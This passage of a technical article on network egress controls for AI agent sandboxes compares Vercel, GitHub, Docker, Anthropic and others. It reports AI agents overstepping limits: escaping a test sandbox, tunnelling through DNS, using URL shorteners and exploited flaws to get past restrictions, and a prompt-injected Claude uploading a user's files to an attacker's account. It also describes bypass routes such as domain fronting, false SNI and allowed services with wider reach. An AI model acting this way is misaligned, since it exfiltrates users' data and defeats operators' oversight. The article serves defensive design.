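*Solo Enterprise for Istio 1.30* announces a "fine-grained" workload identity for Solo.io's commercial mesh. The mesh attests to extra details that the operator defines, so policies can distinguish between pods with the same account. The announcement doesn't explain how the mesh verifies those details. If they came from labels, anyone with permission to edit labels could again change an agent's access.

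### Users and tasks

Even a unique account doesn't show which user or task an agent is serving. Suppose the repair agent works for two customers, each with a private repository on code.example.com. Both jobs use the same account and SNI, so the gateway can't prevent the agent from opening one customer's repository while working for the other.

The code host could prevent it if each request carried proof of the user's authority. Podala Narasimha suggests using OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard way to trade one access token for another. A gateway for the agent's tools exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The receiving service then allows only actions that both the user and the agent are permitted to take.

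Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, address this problem. *AI-Auth* (2026) treats an agent as a workload and combines SPIFFE names with OAuth. When an agent acts for a user, the user delegates authority to it, and services consider the user's identity in their decisions and record it in their audit logs. The presenters of *AI-Auth* told a working group in June that no single technology solves the whole problem, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). *WAG* (2026) lets services grant permissions based on properties of an agent that its platform vouches for, but doesn't cover agents acting for users. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing mechanisms don't adequately control authority that passes from one agent to another across organizations. All of these drafts could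 still change or be abandoned.

These tokens would not help the egress gateway much, because they travel inside the encrypted request and a gateway that only forwards the inner session can't read them. To control egress by user or task, the operator has to either let a proxy read the request or give each job its own workload identity, such as a separate pod and service account.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a system that ties the rules to the sandbox instead. A proxy on the same machine handles each sandbox's outbound requests and has access to the sandbox's ID, so it can apply different rules to each sandbox. It can also add the right credential to a request, so the agent never holds the credential. If the operator starts a new sandbox for every task, the ID also identifies the task. The rules can change during the task. For example, an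 agent might have access to GitHub and the npm package registry while it installs dependencies, then lose access to both before it reads any untrusted text.

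## Vercel, GitHub and Docker: filters built into agent sandboxes

Vercel, GitHub and Docker, like Cloudflare, give each sandbox its own network policy and enforce it before the sandbox's traffic mixes with any other traffic. They can therefore attribute traffic to a sandbox without certificates or a list of pod addresses. If the company runs the repair agent and the ticket agent in separate sandboxes, it can put code.example.com on only the repair agent's allowlist.

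According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent firewall protects one job on one runner, the temporary machine that runs an automated task, and each job has its own allowlist. Docker Sandboxes run each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a separate network for each microVM. Docker's *Network policies*, which covers an earlier version, shows a log that lists the sandbox's name beside every host it contacted. Vercel can forward a sandbox's requests to a proxy that the customer runs, with a signed token that names the team, project and sandbox.

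A sandbox's filter covers only the programs inside that sandbox. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that follow the Model Context Protocol standard. Docker runs local MCP servers on the developer's machine, outside the microVM, and advises developers to treat them as trusted, so a ticket agent could use a tool from one of these servers to contact a host that its own filter would block. GitHub's firewall also covers the MCP servers that an agent starts, because they run in the agent's container.

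The operator also has to protect the policy itself. Vercel lets customers replace a sandbox's policy while the sandbox is running, so the agent's code should never hold the credentials for doing that. GitLab, which hosts code and runs agents on it, lets projects add allowed domains in a file called agent-config.yml. An agent that can edit this file may be able to widen the allowlist for a later run. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, administrators can prevent this with a strict mode that ignores the project's additions.

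### Why Vercel reads the server name

Vercel Sandbox runs untrusted code in microVMs. Its firewall runs on the host machine, where code in the sandbox can't modify it, as Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. Linux networking on the host redirects the sandbox's TCP connections and DNS queries to the firewall. When a domain rule applies, the firewall reads the SNI before it contacts the destination, so a blocked server never receives a connection. AWS achieves this only with session holding. Vercel's firewall decrypts permitted traffic to a domain only if the customer has set rules for changing, forwarding or answering requests to it.

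In a post on X about the launch, cramforce gives three reasons for this design. DNS rules don't work because a program can contain a hardcoded IP address. IP address rules don't work because one address can serve many domains. HTTP proxies work only with programs that are set up to use them, and they handle only HTTP, not the protocols of databases such as Redis and Postgres.

The argument against DNS rules is correct for a filter that only refuses lookups, but not for Cilium, which blocks any address, hardcoded or not, that hasn't appeared in an answer for a permitted name. Cilium's weakness is that sites share addresses, which is the argument against address rules. According to Tuttle, Vercel's firewall still filters DNS, applying the same domain policy to lookups.

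The argument against address rules holds, but a filter that reads the SNI relies on a name the program supplies. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* acknowledges that this permits domain fronting where a provider accepts mismatched requests. Vercel also says that traffic can flow only to endpoints that serve the permitted name, but doesn't explain what enforces this. According to Tuttle, the firewall keeps each connection's original destination and checks that address against the customer's address rules. If it makes no other check, a program could use a false SNI to reach an unrelated server. AWS's address check and Huszty's Istio gateway both close this gap, and an operator should find out whether Vercel does something similar before relying on its claim.

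HTTP proxies can carry any protocol that runs over TCP, so the argument against them is partly wrong. A program sends the proxy a CONNECT request, which asks it to open a tunnel to a named host and port. In practice, though, many database clients can't send that request. SNI filtering also has trouble with Postgres, because a Postgres client opens an unencrypted connection before negotiating TLS. Vercel had to build special handling for that exchange, and the client must require TLS for the domain rule to work.

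Vercel also can't filter plain HTTP by name, although an HTTP proxy does this easily, so customers have to allow such traffic by address. This limit comes from Vercel's implementation, not from interception in general. E2B's *internet access* describes a sandbox firewall that reads the Host header on port 80 and the SNI on port 443. The remaining complaint about proxies, that programs have to be set up to use them, is a good reason not to depend on proxy settings alone.

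### One request through GitHub's firewall

GitHub's firewall puts the agent in one container and Squid, an open-source web proxy, in another. GitHub traces a request to api.github.com through them:

1. A program in the agent's container opens a connection to api.github.com on port 443.
2. Kernel rules in that container replace the destination with Squid's address.
3. Squid checks the requested domain against the blocklist and then the allowlist. It returns an HTTP 403 error if the domain is on the blocklist or on neither list.
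4. If the policy permits the domain, Squid connects to api.github.com. Rules on the host machine accept this connection because it comes from Squid.
5. The program sets up its TLS session with api.github.com through Squid, which by default doesn't decrypt it.

The order of the lists lets an operator allow *.example.com but block internal.example.com. The host's rules drop all other traffic leaving the agent's container, except DNS queries to approved servers, so traffic stays blocked even if Squid crashes or the rules in the container fail to load. Before the agent's code runs, the container loses the privilege needed to change its rules. An attacker with administrator rights on the runner could remove the host's rules, but GitHub accepts that risk because such an attacker could already read the job's secrets.

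GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about where Squid gets the domain name. The text says Squid receives a CONNECT request and takes the name from the SNI, but the diagram shows Squid taking it from the CONNECT request itself, before any TLS message. For a program configured to use the proxy, the diagram must be right about Squid's first decision to allow or block the connection, because the program sends its ClientHello, which contains the SNI, only after Squid accepts the CONNECT request. GitHub's sample error message, in which a blocked program receives the 403 "after CONNECT", also supports the diagram.

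A program that ignores the proxy settings doesn't send a CONNECT request. The kernel rules still redirect its connection to Squid, which first receives a ClientHello whose only host name is the SNI. Squid can use that name if GitHub has configured the port for intercepted TLS. An ordinary proxy port would reject the message as malformed HTTP. The program has no direct route out in either case, but an operator should test which happens, since legitimate tools may also ignore proxy settings.

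GitHub doesn't describe comparing the CONNECT name with the SNI. Without that check, a program could name code.example.com in its CONNECT request and files.example.net, on the same CDN, in its ClientHello. Squid would connect to the address for code.example.com, but the CDN might serve files.example.net. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) is an open-source sandbox whose proxy prevents this by requiring the two names to match and refusing Encrypted Client Hello. The developer fuzz-tested parts of the system with malformed input, including the ClientHello checks, and found nine faults across the system, all since fixed. The name check still can't detect a different Host header inside the encrypted session.

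GitHub's protection against DNS tunnelling is also weaker than its description suggests. The firewall allows DNS queries only to approved servers, which are Google's public resolvers by default, and GitHub says this stops a program from sending data to an attacker's DNS server. It does block direct queries to that server, but a program can still put data in the name it looks up, and a public resolver can pass that name on to the attacker, as a cluster's own resolver can. E2B warns of this gap and says a customer-run resolver is safer, but that resolver must also refuse to look up unapproved names to close the gap.

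Tracekit Box removes DNS from the sandbox. Its microVM has no network card, and the proxy on the host looks up domain names for it. Ghosh cites an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, which the network filter didn't cover.

### Proxies that programs can ignore

Operators usually tell programs about a proxy through environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY, which a program can ignore. Blaxel's *Proxy domains* explains that this sandbox provider's domain filter relies by default on tools using the variables, and that a separate setting enforces it for tools that don't. Without that setting, a program can bypass the filter by ignoring the variables, as in Waldrep's original pods.

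A configured proxy can reliably control traffic when the sandbox has no other route out. Anthropic uses this design in sandbox-runtime, the open-source tool that confines shell commands run by Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, operating system features restrict the commands on the developer's own computer, and a proxy outside the sandbox enforces the list of allowed domains. Anthropic says that on Linux, a relay program called socat carries traffic to the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy settings should therefore fail to connect.

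Processes started by a confined command inherit its restrictions. GitHub rejected a similar design, in which the agent can reach external networks only through a proxy, because it believed that each child process of an MCP server would need its own network namespace. Linux processes normally inherit their parent's namespace, so that objection applies more to separate containers started through Docker than to ordinary child processes.

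Legitimate programs can also fail behind a configured proxy. GitLab's Duo Agent Platform, which runs agents on GitLab's automated job system, uses sandbox-runtime. On June 3, 2026, a configuration change stopped new and uncustomized projects from starting agents when the sandbox was on. According to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026), the agents needed WebSocket connections to GitLab, but the sandbox's proxy didn't support them and the default configuration didn't exempt GitLab's own hosts from the proxy. GitLab reverted the change the same day.

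Developers may respond to such failures by running commands outside the sandbox. Claude Code has a built-in option for this, which lets the agent ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox when the sandbox causes it to fail. The command then goes through the normal permission process, so NVIDIA's warning about people who approve requests without reading them applies. Anthropic provides a setting that turns the option off, which suits agents that handle untrusted text.

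Interception doesn't depend on a program's settings, because the kernel or host takes over each connection wherever the program tries to send it. Docker combines interception with a forward proxy. HTTP and HTTPS programs can use the forward proxy, which they address by name, while a transparent proxy intercepts other TCP connections. Both proxies run on the developer's machine and enforce the network policy. Administrator rights inside the microVM don't give the agent control of either proxy.

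Non-HTTP protocols fare differently in each system:

| System | A program that ignores proxy settings | Non-HTTP protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sandbox-runtime | Has no direct route out | TCP can work if the program supports the SOCKS proxy, which isn't limited to HTTP |
| GitHub's firewall | Kernel rules redirect ports 80 and 443 to Squid | Dropped, including SSH |
| Docker Sandboxes | The transparent proxy applies the policy | TCP needs a matching rule; UDP is off by default; ICMP is always blocked |
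| Vercel Sandbox | The firewall intercepts the connection | Allowed by domain if the firewall can read an SNI, with special handling for Postgres; otherwise by address range |

The sandbox-runtime entry for other protocols is inferred from its separate settings for HTTP and SOCKS proxy ports. Modal's *Networking and security* describes rules close to Vercel's. Modal's domain allowlist covers TLS on port 443, and unencrypted traffic needs an allowed IP address.

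Git can run over SSH, but under GitHub's firewall the repair agent would have to use HTTPS instead. Docker's *Local policy* shows that a rule such as "myhost:22" can allow SSH. SSH has no equivalent of the SNI, so the transparent proxy presumably matches the host's address. The rule may therefore also allow connections to other services at that address and port. By default, Docker also forwards the developer's SSH agent, a program that signs login requests, into the sandbox. The private keys stay outside, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature. A rule that permits SSH to a code host could let the repair agent act there as the developer, so developers who don't need the forwarding should turn it off.

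Neither kind of proxy covers Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using the network. Anthropic warns that access to the Docker socket would effectively give sandboxed code access to the host, where it could bypass the domain filter. GitLab has a setting that allows access to all Unix sockets, which is off by default. Operators should leave it off unless a job needs it.

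### Wildcards and default lists

In Vercel, as in Cilium, *.example.com doesn't match example.com itself. Vercel also accepts a wildcard in the middle of a name, so www.*.com matches www.example.com. Such a pattern restricts little, because anyone can register a .com domain and create a "www" host there. A wildcard is safe only if one trusted party controls every name it can match.

GitLab's default list for sandboxed jobs is short, with five entries in a sample configuration: two names for the local machine, gitlab.com, *.gitlab.com and the service that coordinates the agents. An optional setting adds a recommended list of 171 entries, 10 of them wildcards, for package registries and development tools. GitLab leaves the setting off by default and warns that the domains on this list could be used to exfiltrate data.

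Two of those wildcards, *.s3.amazonaws.com and *.s3.api.aws, cover S3 storage buckets that any Amazon customer can create. Some of the 161 exact names are broad too, including the text-sharing site gist.github.com and the host storage.googleapis.com, which serves many customers' buckets under a single name. The number of wildcards is therefore a poor guide to how many outside parties an agent can reach. The company would do better to start from the five default entries and add only the hosts that the repair agent's own projects need.

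Docker offers three presets. Open allows all outbound TCP traffic, Locked Down starts with no allowed destinations, and Balanced allows a list of AI services, package managers, code hosts, container registries and cloud services. Docker warns that its default domains include broad wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides AI. An edition of *Local policy* for version 0.35.0 adds `*.blob.core.windows.net`, the domain for Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage, where customers can create their own storage accounts. Docker advises users to list the active rules and remove those they don't need.

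Even the Locked Down preset may let some traffic through, because Docker's kits, which package what a particular agent needs, can add network rules that apply under every preset. An explicit deny rule overrides them. Under Balanced and Locked Down, Docker blocks any request that matches no rule and asks the developer whether to approve it, so the allowlist can grow with each approval.

Docker also warned that, in the earlier version, allowing a broad domain such as github.com permitted access to everything on it, including other users' content, and that an agent could use this access to send data out. It said domain fronting might also get traffic past the filter. Docker told users to allow only domains they trusted with their data. The proxy decrypted HTTPS by default. It had a bypass mode for programs that didn't work with decryption, but in that mode it couldn't detect fronting at all.

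Operators also need to take care when moving rules from the earlier version to the current one. The earlier proxy followed the most specific rule, so an operator could block *.example.com and still allow api.example.com. In the current version a deny rule always wins, so the same rules would block api.example.com too. The old mode names were also confusing, because "allowlist mode" allowed everything except listed destinations and "denylist mode" blocked everything except listed destinations.

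An empty list of allowed domains can have opposite effects in different products. On Vercel, a custom policy with no allowed domains or addresses blocks all outbound traffic, including DNS. On Blaxel, an empty list permits everything the operator hasn't forbidden. Before version 0.0.16, a bug in sandbox-runtime left the network restriction unenforced when the policy contained no allowed domains, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. An operator who listed no domains to cut off the network could have left it open.

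### When blocked code cannot exfiltrate data

In its launch announcement, Vercel claimed that compromised code "cannot exfiltrate data" because the firewall blocks any domain not on the allowlist. That shows only that the code can't send data to a blocked domain. To prevent all exfiltration, the sandbox must also stop the code from passing data through any destination the policy allows, including a DNS resolver. Vercel's deny-all mode comes closest to this, because it blocks all outbound traffic and DNS.

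By default, Vercel Sandbox gives each sandbox unrestricted access to the internet, so the claim holds only if the customer sets a stricter policy. Even a custom policy lets the sandbox look up any domain name if it allows address ranges but no domains, and Vercel warns that code can use those lookups to send data out. Address ranges and domain rules also apply independently, so allowing a broad address range defeats a narrow domain list.

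In the announcement's example, the sandbox starts with an open network, installs packages and copies in a dataset. The operator then restricts the sandbox to Vercel's gateway for AI models and starts the agent. But installing packages can run code written by strangers. If a malicious package left a process running, that process could read the dataset and send it anywhere before the operator applied the restriction. The operator can avoid this by creating the sandbox with access only to the package registry, then closing that access before copying in private data.

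The gateway remains reachable while the agent runs and can receive anything the agent includes in its requests. The example later opens access to a storage bucket for the results, and any process in the sandbox can then contact that bucket. Vercel has since described the feature more cautiously. *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan* says that network policies "reduce data exfiltration risk", and the firewall's documentation warns that an allowed domain can still be used to exfiltrate data unless the customer restricts the permissions or sessions attached to it.

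## Data sent to an allowed domain

A rule based on domain names limits where a workload may connect. It doesn't check what the workload sends there, which account at the destination receives it, or whether anyone wanted it sent. Data can therefore leak to an allowed domain without a false SNI or domain fronting, because the program connects to the site it names.

### Two uploads with the same record

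Suppose the repair agent finishes a bug fix and uploads it to the company's repository on code.example.com. Seven minutes later it reads a comment that somebody has planted in a source file, follows the instructions in it, and uploads a file of customer settings to a stranger's repository on the same site. A firewall that reads the SNI and can attribute connections to pods might record the two uploads like this (all the values are invented):

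| Field | First upload | Second upload |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 | 14:09:37 |
| Pod | repair-agent-1 | repair-agent-1 |
| Service account | agents/repair | agents/repair |
| Server name | code.example.com | code.example.com |
| Destination address | 198.51.100.7 | 198.51.100.7 |
| Bytes sent | 48,210 | 48,210 |
| Decision | Allowed | Allowed |

The two records differ only in their times, and both are accurate. The connections come from the repair agent's pod, the address belongs to the code host, and the host's certificate is genuine. Both uploads would pass AWS's address and certificate checks, and would also pass an Istio gateway that checks the agent's account. The uploads differ inside the encrypted request, which names the repository and carries the credentials for it.

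Many logs contain less than this. The log in the earlier version of Docker's sandboxes has one line per host, with the matching rule, the time of the latest request and the number of requests. Docker's sample shows fifteen requests to api.anthropic.com but not their size or the account they used. A log of the agent's tool calls may not reveal the leak either. Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* warns that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to leak data, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call".

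### A stranger's account at Anthropic

The same post describes a real case involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and a proxy limits which domains the code can reach. The proxy has to allow api.anthropic.com, because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service.

Someone outside the company reported that this entry could leak a user's files. In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

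Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", which permits every function that a client can reach through that domain. It had previously thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. When it allowed its API so that Cowork could use the model, it also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

Anthropic fixed this by checking the account as well as the domain. A second proxy decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests made with an attacker's key. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. That placement probably makes the proxy easier to attack. If an agent gains administrator rights inside the virtual machine, Anthropic expects only two of Cowork's six main isolation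 mechanisms to hold, the two enforced outside the machine's kernel.

A single report shows that such a leak is possible but doesn't show how often one would occur. For prompt injection in general, Anthropic cites a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Strangers can send a ticket agent as many messages as they like, so its operator should plan for an attack to succeed occasionally.

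### What commonly allowed domains permit

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) reviews domains that operators often allow. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI suppliers' security, and its review describes possible leaks but doesn't measure how often they work. The table sorts the review's examples by type and adds model APIs from the Cowork case.

| Type of domain | Why operators allow it | What else a client may be able to do there |
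|---|---|---|
| Code hosts, such as github.com | To fetch source code and dependencies | Upload data to a public repository, or fetch more planted instructions |
| Package registries, such as registry.npmjs.org | To install packages | Publish data in a package that an attacker can download |
| Cloud storage, such as *.blob.core.windows.net | To reach one storage container | Write to storage that an attacker has rented |
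| Document services, such as docs.google.com | To read the company's documents | Submit data to a form that an attacker owns |
| Model APIs, such as api.anthropic.com | To call a language model | Store files in another customer's account |

Most of these services are multi-tenant, meaning that many unrelated customers share the same domain. A trustworthy provider may therefore still deliver data to an untrustworthy customer, so a domain's reputation is a poor guide to whether an agent with private data should be able to reach it.

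PromptArmor suggests that operators ask whether an attacker could get an address under the domain, use their own key for its API, or control a place on it where anyone can submit content. Planted instructions can include the attacker's own credentials, as they did in the Cowork case, so an agent may be able to write to a service even without a password from its operator. The question about keys matters most for agents because operators often assume otherwise.

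Blocking uploads while allowing downloads does not fully prevent an agent from sending data out, because on some services a request to open a page can also submit data. A site that an agent only needs to read may also accept posts. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported in September that agents had left about 18,000 posts on DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki, during a web research task. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. They were using the wiki to communicate with one another, but an agent with private data could have posted that data just as easily.

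### Limits on volume and timing

The size and timing of traffic remain visible under encryption, so an operator could set an alarm for large uploads, but it would miss small secrets. A 2 kB private key wouldn't trigger an alarm set at 1 MB per connection. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the key would also go off for nearly every legitimate upload, including the bug fix in the example above, which is about 48 kB.

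A cap on speed has a similar problem. At 10 kB per second, the key takes a fifth of a second to send. Over a day, the same cap allows 864 MB (10 kB × 86,400 seconds), enough for the source code of many companies. To keep the daily total below 2 kB, the operator would have to limit the agent to one byte every 43 seconds, and it could then hardly complete a TLS handshake.

Caps are more useful against bulk theft. A 5 GB customer database would take almost six days to send at 10 kB per second, which gives the operator time to notice. If each sandbox also runs for at most thirty minutes, it can send no more than 18 MB. An attacker who can reach a new sandbox every half hour, however, can still send 864 MB a day.

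Whether anyone notices the traffic also depends on what the operator compares it with. *Challenges implementing egress controls in a large AWS environment* (2025) describes controls for a network that sent many terabytes a day. In a network that sends 5 TB a day, 864 MB is less than 0.02% of the total and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. It would stand out in the record of a single repair agent that normally uploads 20 MB a day. Volume alarms therefore work best when set separately for each pod and destination, which requires reliable attribution. Even then, an agent's normal volume is hard to define, because one task may need a one-line change and the next a large set of test files.

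Some detection services look for suspicious patterns instead of volume. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* recommends GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service. One of its alerts goes off when an address with a bad reputation calls S3's data functions. Another goes off when someone loosens the access rules on a storage bucket and then takes data out with stolen credentials. Neither alert fits the repair agent's second upload, which went from the company's own network to a site the agent uses every day.

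AWS also suggests using such findings to add firewall rules automatically. That works well when data is going to an unknown server. If the data is going to code.example.com, blocking the domain also stops the repair agent's work, so a better automatic response is to shut down only the affected sandbox and revoke its credentials.

### Services that can reach the rest of the internet

An allowed service may have wider network access than the agent. Many companies run a package proxy, a server that downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies for internal use. Suppose the repair agent can reach only the code host and the package proxy, but the proxy can reach any host on the internet. If the agent can get the proxy to fetch an address the agent chooses, the agent can in effect reach the whole internet.

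The company's firewall records two allowed connections, one from the agent to the proxy and one from the proxy to the outside, so it won't show this as a violation. Source address and certificate checks both attribute the outside connection to the proxy. To trace it to the agent, an investigator needs the proxy's record of which client made each request.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) states that a workload able to take over an allowed destination can also reach whatever that destination can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an OpenAI model had escaped a test sandbox and accessed Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Software flaws in allowed services are an old problem. An ordinary build program only makes the requests its developers wrote, but InfoQ (2026) points out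 that an autonomous coding agent can reason about how to exploit the services it can reach.

Some services can extend an agent's reach even without a flaw, because they fetch outside content as a normal feature. Anthropic's second Cowork proxy blocks request headers that would make the API fetch something for the client. Code hosts often run automated jobs on code that users upload, using machines with their own network access. If the repair agent can start such a job, the operator should apply an allowlist to the job's machine or require a person to approve the job first.

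Redirect services can also weaken a check on the address an agent requests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its own fetch tool. A tool that follows redirects should check each new address against the same rules as the first.

GitLab mainly recommends restricting a package proxy's outbound connections to the registries it serves. It also advises operators to block functions that a build client never needs, such as administration, configuration and token renewal, and to protect the proxy as though it faced the internet directly. Monitoring should work better for a package proxy than for a general-purpose agent because the proxy's traffic is repetitive, with mostly short connections and small, successful downloads. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that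 stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any call to an administrative function.

These measures only work for services the company runs. The company can't restrict the outbound connections of a public code host or a model provider. For those services, it has to either turn off the features that fetch outside content, where the provider allows this, or accept that the agent can use them.

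### Host names that belong to one customer

Some providers give each customer, or each storage bucket, a separate host name. An operator can then allow one exact name instead of a wildcard for the whole provider. PromptArmor recommends this for cloud services such as Azure, and Vercel notes that its sandbox firewall can control access to individual S3 buckets. If the company's bucket is the only storage host on the allowlist, an ordinary upload to an attacker's bucket fails.

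Allowing only exact host names is the easiest improvement, since it needs no new software, but it works only if the provider gives each customer a separate host name. Public code hosts usually put the customer's name in the path after the domain, where encryption hides it. Anthropic's API uses one host name for all its customers. In both cases, allowing only the exact host name doesn't stop an agent from sending data to another customer's account.

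Even where customers have separate names, the firewall reads the name from the SNI, so domain fronting remains possible. Operators also need to remove an allowlist entry when they delete the bucket or virtual machine behind it, because some providers let another customer register a released name. The old entry would then give the agent access to that customer's resource.

### Private endpoints that check the account

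Cloud providers see the decrypted request and know which account owns each resource, so they can make checks that the customer's firewall can't. On AWS, an operator can reach S3 through a private VPC endpoint and attach a policy to that endpoint. One of AWS's example policies denies every S3 operation unless the bucket belongs to the company's own organization (AWS's term for a group of accounts managed together).

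This blocks an upload to a stranger's bucket even if the agent uses the stranger's valid credentials, because the rule depends on who owns the bucket. If Anthropic's API had offered customers an equivalent, it would have addressed the weakness in the Cowork case. The company running the agents also doesn't have to run a decrypting proxy or make its agents trust a new certificate authority.

The policy applies only to traffic that uses the endpoint. If the firewall's allowlist still contains .amazonaws.com, a program may be able to reach a bucket outside the organization over the public internet. The operator should remove that entry once the endpoint works, then confirm that an upload to an outside bucket fails.

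An agent could also copy private data to a bucket that the company owns but outsiders can read. The endpoint policy would allow this because the bucket belongs to the right organization. AWS resource control policies can block access to the company's buckets from outside the organization, and AWS's IAM Access Analyzer finds resources that outsiders can already reach. Databricks similarly argues that network controls on its own data platform close unauthorized routes, while a separate set of permissions has to govern what authorized users and programs do with the data.

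These endpoint policies cover the cloud provider's services, which usually don't include a public code host. A company with sensitive source code could run its own code host on a private network, where strangers have no accounts. The repair agent could then upload only to repositories that the company controls, though the operator would still need to stop the agent from making a repository public or adding an outside user.

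### Read-only mirrors

Many agents need to download from a public service but never upload to it. The operator can give them a mirror, an internal copy that serves files and accepts no changes. If the repair agent installs packages from a mirror, the company can remove the public registry from the agent's allowlist, and the agent can no longer publish a package there.

The protection depends on where the mirror gets its files. A mirror that holds a fixed set of approved packages needs no internet connection while agents are using it. A package proxy that downloads missing packages on request is more convenient, but it has the inherited reach described above. It also sends the name of each requested package to the public registry, much as a DNS resolver passes on the name in a query. GitLab's alert for repeated requests for missing packages could reveal misuse, but a few short requests might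 not trigger it. Refusing any package that isn't on an approved list prevents such misuse, but it delays projects that need a new package.

A mirror doesn't remove malicious packages that somebody copied into it, and it can fall behind on security fixes. It also can't receive the repair agent's finished work. To deliver that work, the operator could let the agent write to an internal staging repository and have a separate program or a person move approved changes to the code host. The agent then has no direct path to the public site, but the control depends partly on the reviewer. A human reviewer may stop paying close attention. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic saw the same loss of attention that NVIDIA warns about. The comparison is not exact, because reviewing one finished change is less work than approving every command.

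### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

An agent can't leak a secret it never receives. In February 2026, Anthropic tested an agent that had access to secrets. One of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, defenses that look for text contradicting the user's wishes had nothing to detect.

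A strict allowlist would have blocked that server, but not an upload of the same credentials to a stranger's account on an allowed domain. Keeping the credentials file outside the sandbox protects against both. Anthropic names this and egress control as the two defenses that work in such a case.

Cowork follows this approach. It keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with narrower permissions that lasts for one session and that Anthropic can revoke separately. In other designs, like Cloudflare's, a proxy adds the credential. Either way, a thief gains less, because the sandbox holds a short-lived token or none.

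Removing credentials doesn't protect the data the agent needs for its work. The ticket agent has to read customers' messages to summarize them, and in the Cowork case the user had chosen to share the files with Claude. The operator can still reduce the amount of data at risk by giving the agent one customer's messages at a time, or by removing account numbers and addresses that the summary doesn't need.

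### No live internet access

When protecting private data matters more than convenience, the operator can block all outside access. Vercel suggests its deny-all mode for agents that work on private data. The operator copies the necessary files and packages into the sandbox before the work starts and collects the results afterwards.

An agent that uses a hosted model still has to call it. Cowork's current design separates those calls from the code that Claude writes. The loop that calls the model runs on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, while the code runs inside. With a similar division, the ticket agent's code could run with no network access. The model provider would still receive whatever text the loop sent, and any web tool that ran alongside the loop would need its own restrictions.

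Anthropic has recently limited its own use of the live internet. Its post of October 9, 2026 describes four types of unintended behavior by Claude in evaluations and internal use. Besides using URL shorteners, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world effects.

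Anthropic responded by extending its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, a report from the news agency ANI in The Tribune. The restrictions are to stay until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that Anthropic cut live web access for these internal evaluations. The reports do not concern Anthropic's customer products.

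Anthropic's new detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in the company's tests, according to the Tribune. The company already knew about those cases, which may explain why it didn't rely on the tools alone. Offline tests, though, can't show how a model behaves on live websites that change and respond to it.

Removing access also works only if the environment is actually offline. In July, Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left an evaluation environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the following month, describes a classifier that detects when a model unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

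## Egress proxies that decrypt the traffic

The two uploads to code.example.com differ only inside the encrypted request. A proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic can read that request, so it can allow the first upload and refuse the second. Anthropic's second Cowork proxy does this for one service, and AWS Network Firewall can do it when TLS inspection is on. Several newer systems decrypt most or all of an agent's web traffic.

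*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a design for confining coding agents. Programs can connect only to their own machine and to AgentBouncer's proxy, which filters web requests by method, URL and body. The method, such as GET or POST, is the word at the start of a request that specifies the kind of operation.

### Two sessions instead of one

Normally an agent's program sets up a single TLS session with a site. TLS interception replaces it with two sessions that meet at the proxy. For a request from the repair agent to code.example.com, the steps are typically these:

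1. Before the agent starts, the operator creates a certificate authority (CA) and adds its certificate to the sandbox's trust store, the list of authorities whose certificates programs accept.
2. The program opens a connection to code.example.com, and the sandbox's network sends it to the proxy.
3. The proxy reads the SNI, creates a certificate for code.example.com and signs it with the operator's CA.
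4. The program accepts the certificate because it trusts the CA. It completes the handshake with the proxy and sends its request, which the proxy decrypts.
5. The proxy compares the request with its rules. If no rule allows the request, the proxy returns an error.
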